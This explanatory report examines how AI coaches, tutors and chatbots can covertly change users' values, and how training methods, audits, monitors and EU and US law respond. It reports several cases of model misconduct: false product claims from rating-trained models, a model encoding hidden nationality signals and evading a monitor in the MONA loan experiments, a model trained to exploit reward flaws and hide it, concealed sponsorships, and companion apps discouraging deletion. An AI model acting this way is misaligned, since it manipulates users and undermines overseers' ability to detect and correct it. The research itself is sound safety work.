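The moment-by-moment criterion gives a tie at 10 over two months. This criterion resembles training a recommender system on clicks over a long period, since each click reflects what the person wants at the time. According to Carroll and colleagues, training a chatbot on people's comparisons of finished answers is closer to judging by final values, because the raters judge after the answer has had its effect. A developer can therefore adopt a criterion that rewards changing people without realising it has chosen a criterion at all.

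Both criteria also require comparing an 8 given under one set of values with a 5 given under another, and philosophers disagree about whether such scores are comparable. If they aren't, the criteria may favor the shift only because it made Dana easier to please.

The fourth criterion depends on a guess about whether Dana would have come to value adventure on her own. If the chance is above 37.5%, the criterion favours shifting her. Requiring her different selves to agree avoids both this guess and the comparison between selves. Carroll and colleagues add that the AI should choose an acceptable option only if no other acceptable option is better for one self and worse for none. But doing nothing always passes the agreement test, and in many situations it is the only option that does.

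They also consider three other criteria. Forbidding any effect on how a person's values develop would rule out much of what a coach is for. Looking only one step ahead can still reward clickbait. Declaring one set of values correct requires someone to decide which values those are.

### A student who does not yet value mathematics

Defending a person's initial values can prevent them from growing. Suppose Leo, who is fifteen, sees no point in mathematics. By his present values, an hour of getting answers from his AI tutor scores 6 and an hour of working through problems scores 2. By the values he would have after a year of working through problems, the scores are 1 and 9. A tutor that maximises his initial values will give him answers every year, so he will never develop the values that would lead him to prefer the problems.

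The obstacle is smaller if Leo already wants something that mathematics would help him get. If he hopes to become a pilot, his present values give him a reason to learn mathematics even if he never enjoys it.

If a teacher at school got Leo interested, the tutor could have an incentive to steer him back, because it would still score everything by his old values. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking Leo each term what he wants might not solve the problem, because a student who has only ever been given answers may keep asking for them.

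In a simulation in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), the more firmly AI systems held to users' past preferences, the worse the users did. The paper suggests that quickly updating the system's model of each user may offset some of this harm. But a tutor that quickly adapts to whatever its student now wants will also adapt to wants that the tutor helped create.

Judging by initial values doesn't always prevent change, either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that maximises his initial values pushes him to become a poet and keeps him at it even after he comes to hate it.

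Requiring agreement lets Leo's tutor do a little more. The tutor could teach him probability through the football results he already follows, as long as the lessons are better than having no tutor even by his present values. Good teachers often find ways to do this, but the rule would exclude worthwhile learning that is dull at first.

### Why the scores are not enough

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula based on these scores can always give the right answer. They compare two cases. In one, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He would hate this beforehand and welcome it afterwards. In the other, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, to work out. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once she has energy she wants the trainer to keep nudging her.

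In both cases, the push scores −100 by the person's values before the change and 100 by their values after it. Any rule based only on these scores must therefore treat Bob and Diana alike, yet most people would want to protect Bob, and many would let Diana's trainer speak up. The trainer isn't obviously right, since Diana may have good reason to want to be left in peace. But her case looks different if she hired the trainer, knew what it would do and could switch it off. The scores don't include these facts about how the change came about.

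Carroll and colleagues concede that a fuller model could include such facts, but they think it would be very hard to elicit everything relevant from real people. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* sets the goal of avoiding causing illegitimate changes in people's values without preventing legitimate ones. To do that, a developer needs signs that distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

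### Testing the signs of legitimate influence

**Disclosure of the goal.** If users know what a system is trying to get them to do, it isn't steering them covertly. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned to it, whatever the participant preferred. It influenced people more when it drew on their personal context, although it offered no new evidence and they found it no more trustworthy. The paper recommends that the screen constantly show which outcome the AI is advancing, whose objective that serves, which personal details it has used and which arguments it emphasised because of them.

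Disclosing an aim isn't enough to rule out manipulation, because some manipulation, such as the guilt trip about cancelling, is open about its aim. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites a similar argument by Klenk. Requiring disclosure can also be too strict. Leo's tutor can praise his effort in order to build his confidence without announcing that aim, as long as it answers truthfully if he asks.

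*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that people care about how their preferences change as well as what they end up wanting. Dana might welcome her AI coach's reminders to run but object to shaming, though either could get her to run. Her consent therefore has to cover the method as well as the direction of change. It also has to be specific, because if she asked only to become a better person, the coach could claim permission for almost anything.

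What a person consented to earlier can also conflict with what they ask for later. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that instruction and order fast food. It isn't clear which instruction the assistant should follow, though it would have had better guidance if Alice had also said at the start how she could cancel the rule, perhaps by giving a day's notice.

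The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences transform what a person values. Coming to love mathematics could be one of these for Leo, and he can't know beforehand what it would be like. He can still agree to try it for a term and then reconsider.

**Reasons the user can examine.** This sign can reveal influence that disclosure misses. In the study of personal context, the extra influence didn't come from new evidence, although some of it may have come from showing people why the existing evidence mattered to them. Habits are harder to judge. If Dana's coach suggests leaving her running shoes by the door, the trick may work whether or not she thinks about it, but she can still examine the reason for using it. That is probably enough, since otherwise nobody could legitimately help her form a habit. Leo may not yet understand the reasons that will matter most to him later. His tutor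 can start with reasons he already cares about, but it shouldn't invent career prospects to keep him working.

**Ability to leave.** Users may find it hard to leave even when there is a cancel button. Kirk and colleagues report that Replika's companions have discouraged users from deleting the app, and that some users have grieved when companion services shut down. People may also stay because they don't recognise the manipulation. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites research in which users mistook some manipulative behaviour for ordinary help.

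For a coach, a more useful test is what the person can do without it. If Dana can't bring herself to run after a week without the app, she isn't entirely free to cancel, even though the subscription page lets her. But difficulty leaving doesn't prove manipulation, since a good friend is also hard to leave. And the fact that Bob could stop watching conspiracy videos whenever he liked doesn't rule out manipulation, because he may have been changed so that he no longer wants to.

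Suppose Dana reads the coach's instructions, learns what other versions would have told her, and still approves of how she has changed. Her informed approval would be better evidence of help than a five-star rating from someone who knows none of this. This test fits the account by Sharma and colleagues, who count a change as genuine moral learning if the user has reflected on it and feels that the new view is authentically theirs.

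However, the influence may have altered the judgement people use to endorse it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that changes users' views of what counts as manipulation. These users would look back on being tricked and call it legitimate persuasion, and more information wouldn't help them.

One partial remedy is to ask Dana for her judgment both before and after the coaching. Before it starts, she could write down which changes she would welcome and which would alarm her. She could then review the results after some weeks away from the coach. Her earlier judgment may be too narrow, as Leo's is, and her later one may still be under the coach's influence, so neither alone should be enough to reject a change. But a change she accepts both times is hard to call manipulation. If the coach produces a change she had ruled out in advance, and the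 operator profits from it, the operator should have to justify it.

None of these signs is decisive alone, but together they can separate cases that the scores cannot. If Diana hired her trainer to get her to exercise, she knows its goal, has agreed to it and can weigh the reasons for exercising. Bob did not ask to become a conspiracy theorist and would have refused. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort in the fact that people usually help one another acceptably without a complete theory of how to do it.

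### Discovery, reflection and virtue

Dana asked for help with running, and a developer can serve that goal without a view on how she should live. But the developer still has to decide which values, if any, its model should encourage in users who haven't asked for that.

The case for leaving people to discover their own values is strongest where reasonable people disagree. This approach stops a few companies from pushing millions of people towards the same outlook, and it suits a developer that knows little about its users' lives. *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes OpenAI's rules for its models as close to this approach. Under these rules, a model must not adopt benefiting society as an independent goal, and it should assume by default that users weakly favour human flourishing.

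Help is hard to tell from manipulation because people often have no settled view for the developer to respect. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an AI how to vote. This person may have only weak opinions, no fixed way of thinking the question through, and no objection to many different kinds of answer. The model's habits will then influence the decision even if the developer meant to stay neutral.

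Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, defends a middle position in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. He wants AI systems to help people reflect on their values and consider effects on others, without promoting a particular moral view. Some evidence suggests that reflection helps. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research in which people prompted to think about trade-offs stated more stable preferences.

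A stable preference isn't necessarily the person's own, though. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. Slanted questions could therefore steer a person's reflection, much as they steered the recommendations to Li's simulated shoppers.

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes that when a user has missed an important ethical consideration, the AI should sometimes raise it openly and let the user decide how much it matters. Dana's coach might mention that leaving this week would force a colleague to finish their project alone, and then help her write her resignation letter if she still wants to go.

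Wiblin objects that many people find it creepy for an AI to weigh a request against its own agenda for improving the user. They might accept this from a company whose values they share, but would find it disturbing from one whose values they reject. Worse, Forethought recognises that a company could use supposedly prosocial aims to gain influence, for instance by steering public opinion on regulation. It proposes restricting these aims to uncontroversial ones and publishing them. Publication lets outsiders object to the stated aims, but Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear how such documents relate to what models do.

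Openly promoting some virtues also has a respectable history. Kanwal and Tran trace it to Aristotle, who thought moral education should train people's desires through habit. They note that many institutions deliberately encourage tolerance and self-control, and that public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. An AI coach that advertises itself as teaching patience or a religious way of life can claim the same justification, because its users chose it for that purpose.

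Promoting contested virtues through a general chatbot is much harder to justify. People who came for help with a spreadsheet didn't ask for moral training, and a company isn't accountable to them the way a state school is accountable to voters. But a model can act on a virtue without urging users to adopt it. Honesty is the clearest example, since users can't discover their own values through an adviser that lies to them.

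### If no default is neutral

All three positions face the objection that developers shape their users whatever design they choose. Kanwal and Tran argue that no system that structures interaction is neutral, because every design makes some actions easier and others harder. A coach that never asks about Dana's friends may teach her to treat her troubles as private, while one that keeps asking may lead her to seek their advice. Several of the formal criteria also rely on an option of doing nothing, which is hard to define for a chatbot that has to reply.

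A developer can't be completely neutral, because it has to choose some defaults, such as the order in which Dana's app lists its plans, but that doesn't excuse choosing defaults that exploit her. A developer can still be neutral on a particular question. Dana's coach can present the case for leaving her job as carefully as the case for staying, even though favoring careful reasoning is not itself neutral.

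Competition doesn't make these choices for the developer either. MacAskill and Davidson accept that the pressure to satisfy users narrows the range of characters a company can sell, but they argue that the range is still wide. Some changes might benefit people considerably without annoying them enough to make them switch to another product. The developer is responsible for what it chooses within that range. If two defaults would help Dana equally and the developer chooses the one that also keeps her subscribed, it should be able to give a reason other than revenue.

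## Which training and testing methods reduce covert steering?

A developer can change the ratings it trains on, stop rewarding a model for changing its users, test the model before release, or help users spot manipulation. Methods of each kind have had some success in experiments. But the papers that introduced the training methods reported tests on small models, games and simulations, not deployed chatbots. Automated checks for manipulative language are also bad at predicting how much a conversation will change someone's mind.

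### Ratings given after the consequences

Asking people what they want, instead of counting their clicks, can improve the training signal, but a chatbot trained on stated preferences may learn to flatter. People also often can't judge advice, and so can't say what they want from it, until they have acted on it.

A rating given straight after a conversation depends on how the user expects things to turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced those expectations. Training on such ratings rewards the chatbot for making people too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore have evaluators rate advice after seeing its consequences. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and exposing people to harmful ones would be unethical, so the researchers simulate them with a language model, which predicts what the user would do with the advice and what would happen next. The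 simulated result depends on the facts and not on how the chatbot described them, so praising a bad product no longer raises the score.

The main test used a shopping chatbot. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger model played the customers and supplied the ratings. Training small Llama models on immediate ratings made the simulated customers more satisfied but led them to make worse purchases. One of these models claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did, while a model trained with simulated hindsight told the customer that none had it.

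Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with one of the two versions. Each choice scored −1 if the product failed the requirement, 0 if the person bought nothing, and up to 1 if they bought the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product met the requirement (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
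| Average value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that looked only at them would have had no reason to prefer the more honest version. On tests outside shopping, the hindsight model made up fewer facts, but its sycophancy score fell only slightly, from 0.685 before training to 0.667, where lower is better.

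The method worked in the shop because a customer who wanted an 8K television still wanted one after buying it. Liang and colleagues define the user's benefit by one fixed set of preferences, but a coach can change what its user wants or how she judges the coach. Encouraging dependence lowered Dana's approval of her coach at first but raised it later, so training on ratings from the first session would discourage dependence, while training on ratings from the tenth would reward it. Delaying a rating helps if the user has learned more about the advice in the meantime, but it can make things worse if the coach has changed her preferences or standards.

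Simulated hindsight might avoid part of this problem, because someone other than Dana could evaluate the coach. If the simulation showed that she could no longer run without the app, that evaluator could give the coach a lower rating. But predicting how months of coaching would affect her confidence is much harder than checking a television's resolution. The evaluator would also have to decide whether a change in her was good, which Leo's case shows can be hard.

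### Giving no credit for changing the user

A developer can avoid some of these judgements by making sure the system gains nothing from changing the user. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) apply this idea to what they call delicate states, such as a person's political beliefs, which are easy to manipulate and for which it is hard to say what outcome we want.

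Let $a$ stand for what Dana's coach does, $Z$ for how her delicate state develops, and $U(a, Z)$ for the total reward. Ordinary training maximises $U(a, Z_a)$, where $Z_a$ is the state that the coach's own behaviour produces. A path-specific objective instead maximises

$$U(a, Z_{\bar{a}})$$

where $Z_{\bar{a}}$ is how her state would have developed if the coach had taken some default action $\bar{a}$. The coach still earns credit for a clear explanation or a good running route. It gets none for reactions that improve because Dana has come to depend on it.

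The table shows the earlier example scored in several ways. Under the path-specific objective, a coach that encourages dependence loses 0.05 in the first session, and its later sessions are scored as if Dana had not become dependent, so encouraging dependence never raises its total score.

| What the developer scores | Simply helps | Encourages dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in the first session | 0.60 | 0.55 |
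| Approval in the tenth session | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Total approval over ten sessions | 6.00 | 7.30 |
| Total over ten sessions, path-specific | 6.00 | 5.95 |

A system with this objective can still take its users' state of mind into account. In one of the paper's tests, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way, but if the person ends up in the river by accident, it uses the short path. Similarly, Dana's coach could still respond to her anxiety about work, but it would have no incentive to make her anxious.

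The researchers also tried the method on the toy news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built. The simulated readers' interests still drifted, but more slowly, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the readers grew more interested in whatever they saw. A system with no incentive to change people can therefore still change them by accident.

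The method also needs an estimate of how Dana would have developed with a default coach. Experiments can't measure this beyond a single step without further assumptions. And the developer has to decide which parts of her to treat as delicate. If a tutor's designers treated a student's mathematical skill as delicate, the tutor would get no credit for the benefits of teaching it.

In their 2022 paper on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues propose using a model of users to predict how a recommender would shift their preferences, then penalising shifts that stray too far from a baseline, such as how those preferences would have developed without the recommender. This can catch accidental shifts as well as profitable ones. But it can also penalise welcome shifts, such as Leo's new interest in mathematics, if they stray too far from the baseline. The paper's tests used simulated users.

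The timing of a penalty also matters. The one-off penalty in the earlier example failed over ten sessions, but subtracting at least 0.15 in each session that Dana remained dependent would cancel the gain, however many sessions there were.

### Approving each step in advance

When sessions are scored one at a time, a tutor gets no credit for exercises whose benefits come later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to restore that credit by training each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be in future. An experienced teacher could approve a hard exercise and disapprove of a suggestion that Dana can't judge her own progress. Whether she later renews her subscription would not affect either score.

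One experiment with MONA shows why the method can work even when the overseer can't detect the problem. A model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then approve or reject the loan using only its summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, it did not learn to do this, because the reward for the summary did not depend on the later decision.

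The same could apply to a coach that steers by asking slanted questions. Each question may look harmless, as Li's did, and earn the coach a reward only later, when it makes a recommendation. If the developer treated each question as a separate step, MONA would remove the reward for using questions to set up that recommendation.

The method can't prevent manipulation that earns reward within a single reply, such as sycophancy, an example Farquhar and colleagues give. It would therefore have done little to prevent most of the harmful behaviour that Williams and colleagues produced, which appeared in conversations of one or two exchanges. A model also has an incentive to manipulate whoever approves its steps. If Dana is the overseer, the model could win her approval by flattering her.

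The overseer's judgement must also be independent of what happens next. In a further loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, and the model again learned to signal nationality. They cite this as a reason to be wary of hindsight feedback, which also depends on outcomes. Hindsight feedback is better suited to exposing false claims about a product, and advance approval to preventing strategies that develop over many sessions. A developer can't simply combine them, because hindsight feedback brings back the information about outcomes that MONA deliberately leaves out.

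Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought the risks were still limited and MONA can make a model less capable. The model won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. As with other short-horizon training, an operator could also undo MONA's effect by keeping whichever version of a coach got the most renewals.

### What tests of a finished model can find

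Filtering training conversations and adding safety data did not reliably prevent manipulation in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, so developers also have to test the trained model. One way is to count its manipulative replies. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that manipulative design patterns, such as flattery and favouring particular brands, appeared in about half of conversations across 14 models tested with the DarkBench benchmark.

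Another test is to ask a model to manipulate someone and see whether it refuses. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) told models to persuade users to accept clearly harmful ideas, including violence and human trafficking. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Gemini's rate fell from about 90% to about 25% with a setting that made it reason for longer, but the rates for earlier versions of Gemini had fluctuated with no clear trend. The results for GPT and Claude show that developers can train models to refuse extreme requests.

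The models may still go along with quieter forms of steering. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 usually concealed the sponsorship when they mentioned a sponsored flight. An operator that wants Dana to renew doesn't need to ask for anything a model would recognise as extreme.

Counting manipulative replies also reveals little about their effect. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom ask GPT-4o for advice on everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. In four of the six versions, the chatbot had a hidden incentive, either harmful or well-meaning, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

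The researchers then used GPT-4o to apply instructions from four earlier systems for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Eight of the nine resulting scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with how much people's beliefs changed. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was, had a correlation of 0.14, which is still very weak.

Asking models to predict each person's final rating worked better. Without information about the person's background, four models predicted changes that correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. But their predictions were off by 14 to 17 points on average. People's ratings moved by about 16 points on average, so assuming that nobody had changed their mind would have been about as accurate. Adding personality scores and demographic details made no consistent difference.

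Detectors still have some use despite these results, because pressuring someone is a process harm even if it fails. Shen and colleagues accept that detecting tactics is valuable in its own right. The main comparison also counted changes in either direction, so it didn't distinguish people the chatbot had persuaded from people who reacted against it. But as DeepMind's experiments had also suggested, a developer can't assume that a model with fewer flagged replies has less influence on its users.

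Farquhar and colleagues warn that if developers include a detector in the training score, a capable model may learn to avoid detection and keep the behaviour. Their loan experiment is only weak evidence for this. The model hid nationality from a monitor that penalised any mention of it, but it also did so in one run where the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions.

A developer that wants to know how much a coach influences people therefore has to test it on people. It could follow DeepMind's design, which assigns participants at random and measures both their beliefs and their actions. Before releasing a new version of Dana's coach, for example, the operator could give it to some volunteers and the old version to others, then check how many in each group could keep running after a few weeks without the app.

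An audit can also search for the goal behind a model's behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the preference models used to score it, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings. The fourth could only chat with the model and did not find it. Most outsiders who want to audit a commercial coach can also only chat with it. In addition, the researchers had planted a single objective, and a tendency that a model picked up gradually from users' ratings might be harder to recognise as a goal.

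### Warning users during a conversation

Users can sometimes protect themselves, like the customers who asked for a neutral comparison of flights, but they have to know what to compare. Two experiments from 2026 tested software that monitors the conversation for them.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes software that labels a chatbot's manipulative replies. A user who opens a label sees the suspect phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might affect them and the hidden incentive it could serve. The researchers had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot trying to steer them towards a harmful belief. People moved 15.3 points towards that belief on a 100-point scale without the labels, and 3.3 points with labels that began after the chatbot's third reply.

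This is a large effect, especially since a "Sponsored" label and a warning made little difference in the bookselling experiment. DISARM gives people much more detail, but it also read the tactic that the manipulating chatbot planned before writing each reply, which it wouldn't be able to do in real use. When two researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier agreed with them hardly more often than chance.

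The experiment doesn't show how the labels would affect people's response to honest advice, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. People saw an early notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, which may have led them to discount everything it wrote. If so, similar warnings could make people reject good advice too.

AI Watchdog uses a classifier to check the text of a conversation for five patterns, such as flattery or bias towards a brand. When it detects one, an animated dog beside the chat barks. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested it on 150 people, split into five groups of 30. The participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot instructed to use these patterns at ten points.

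| Type of help | Steered recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing plus a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that users had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss produced a statistically clear improvement over no help. For example, 13% of that group chose a more expensive, lower-rated hotel that the chatbot had praised, compared with 50% of those without help. Because the groups were so small, the experiment may have missed effects of the other methods, and it doesn't show that requiring a written answer is worse than letting people dismiss the warning.

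In the group with dismissible warnings, the classifier caught nearly nine of the ten planned patterns on average, but it also raised about four alarms at other points. It probably did better than the classifier in the DISARM study because the patterns were easier to spot. This chatbot had instructions to compliment the user or claim a human memory at set moments, while the DISARM chatbot chose among 17 tactics and backed off when people resisted. A coach that steers mainly by leaving out information would be even harder for a monitor to catch.

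People changed their choices without becoming better at recognising manipulation. Across all five groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, and those who received warnings reported no greater awareness of manipulation afterwards. Similarly, DISARM's users trusted the chatbot much less, but fewer than one in twenty of their messages challenged its motives, and their most common response was to continue the conversation. The researchers worry that a warning system could become a "protective honeypot" that reassures people it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot when they would do better to leave.

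A monitor could also steer people itself. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe their software as a second layer of persuasion, and a company with other aims could use it to influence users without their noticing. Because a monitor reads every message, it could also identify which users are easiest to influence. The researchers recommend that monitors run on the user's own device and that independent auditors check them, but their prototype's classifier ran on the researchers' server.

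Who supplies the monitor matters as much as how well it works. If the operator of Dana's coach supplied it, the monitor could flag the coach for suggesting the free running club but not for trying to make her feel guilty about cancelling.

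## Which laws and company commitments restrain developers?

The company that runs Dana's coach has little reason to warn her about the coach's guilt trips unless a law or a promise requires it to. European law bans manipulative AI only when significant harm is likely, so the ban may not cover mild, gradual steering. US authorities can act against deceptive or unfair practices, but no court has yet upheld the allegations behind their 2026 actions against AI companies. China forbids companion services from encouraging dependence, though its fines are small. AI companies' published principles place more limits on their models and business customers than on the companies' own metrics.

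### The European bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI systems, and Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities. Both bans have applied since February 2025. Breaking them can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* sets out what each ban requires. The guidelines advise regulators but do not bind courts. A system breaks the ban on manipulation only if it meets all the conditions below.

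| Condition | What the law requires | The guilt trip about cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably yes, because it turns what Dana confided against her |
| Distortion of behaviour | The technique appreciably impairs an informed decision and leads to a different one | Possibly, if she would otherwise have cancelled |
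| Significant harm | The changed behaviour causes serious physical, psychological or financial harm, or is reasonably likely to | Probably not, if she loses only another month's fee |

The ban on manipulative techniques applies even if nobody planned them. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns to manipulate because it can "game" training on human feedback, as the models trained by Williams and colleagues did. The ban also covers pressure that people notice but cannot resist, so it can apply even though Dana sees what the guilt trip is for. A developer can avoid liability for incidental manipulation if it took suitable precautions, which gives it a legal reason to test its models.

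A regulator has to prove only that the message was likely to change Dana's decision, not that it did. Regulators normally consider how the average member of the affected group would respond, but the Commission lets them look at particular individuals when manipulation is personalised. Without that exception, a coach that manipulated only 2% of its users might pass, because its average user would not be manipulated. Minor influence doesn't count, and keeping someone chatting for another minute and a half is probably minor.

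Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the coach's guilt trips keep 100,000 people subscribed for three extra months at €15 a month. Each person loses €45, for a total of €4.5 million. The Commission considers how many people are affected, but also requires the effect on each person to be material and significant. On that reading, a firm could take a small sum from each of many customers without breaking the ban.

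In principle, the ban can cover slow steering. The Commission recognises that psychological harm can build up over time, and gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and could contribute to suicidal behaviour. But it says the ban does not cover a companion whose human-like design makes users more engaged but is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. Dana's coach falls somewhere between these two examples if it has left her feeling unable to run alone but otherwise well. A regulator would also have to link her loss of confidence to a long series of mild messages and rule out other causes in her life.

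If the coach pushed her into resigning, the financial harm could easily be significant. Proving that the coach caused her to resign would still be difficult, because she was already thinking about leaving.

The ban also doesn't protect people's reasoning for its own sake. The Commission concludes, for example, that a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking falls outside the ban because significant harm is unlikely. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, process harm is not enough without a serious outcome harm. The Commission adds that regulators should read the bans narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and lead to the highest fines.

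The separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It does not require proof that the system impaired an informed decision. Leo is covered because he is fifteen. The Commission gives the example of a system that simulates emotions in a way that makes children unhealthily attached to it and manipulates how long they use it. Loneliness does not qualify as a vulnerability under this ban, although exploiting it can fall under the ban on manipulation. Temporary unemployment can qualify, so Dana might gain this protection after resigning, although she lacked it when the coach was advising her to resign.

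European consumer law fills part of the gap. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a commercial decision they would not otherwise take. It does not require significant harm, and a trader can break it even with accurate information if the presentation distorts the decision. Guilt-tripping a user into renewing a subscription is therefore easier to challenge under consumer law than under the AI Act. But the directive covers purchases and other dealings with traders, so it would be less useful against a coach that changed what Dana thinks of herself.

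### Rules for the most advanced models

The EU also places duties on the companies that train the most advanced general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, offers them a voluntary way to show they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four kinds of risk, including harmful manipulation. They must test their models, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, reduce risks above that level and report to the Commission's AI Office.

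The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. It emphasises multi-turn conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. That definition fits a covert election campaign better than a coaching app's efforts to keep its customers. It might still cover a serious enough slant in a model that hundreds of millions of people use.

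Enforcement has only recently begun. The European Commission announced that it would start enforcing the EU AI Act's bans and its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Commission can now evaluate those models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before those powers took effect. The AI Office shares enforcement with national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor. No published decision appears to apply the manipulation ban to an AI tutor, coach or companion.

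### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's bans. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against deceptive or unfair practices in most industries. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

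The unfairness test may suit mild steering better than the AI Act does. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC said that a small harm to many people can be substantial. The €4.5 million in the example above could therefore count as substantial even though nobody lost more than €45. But the FTC also said that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so the test would apply more easily to unwanted renewals than to a loss of confidence.

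In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots, including how they make money from engagement. Its 2026 investigation goes further because it could lead to litigation. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) says that on 14 October the agency sent both companies demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives twelve days later. The demands do not establish that either company broke the law, and they reportedly focus on safety incidents, not covert steering.

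Eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts on the day the FTC sent its demands for documents. Their claims come closer to alleging manipulation. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes their argument that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging, won users' trust and then abused it by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. Florida had sued in June, and British Columbia in September. No court has yet decided whether the states' account is true. To prove it, the states would probably need internal records showing what OpenAI rewarded and what it knew about the effects.

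Courts have gone further with social media. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their services, in a case brought by a young woman who had used them heavily since childhood. The verdict shows that a jury can hold a company responsible for the design of a service as well as for what appears on it. But it concerned one person's injuries, and a chatbot's makers could argue that their product works differently. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta has also agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. A settlement is not a court's finding, so it can't establish that engagement ranking caused the harm.

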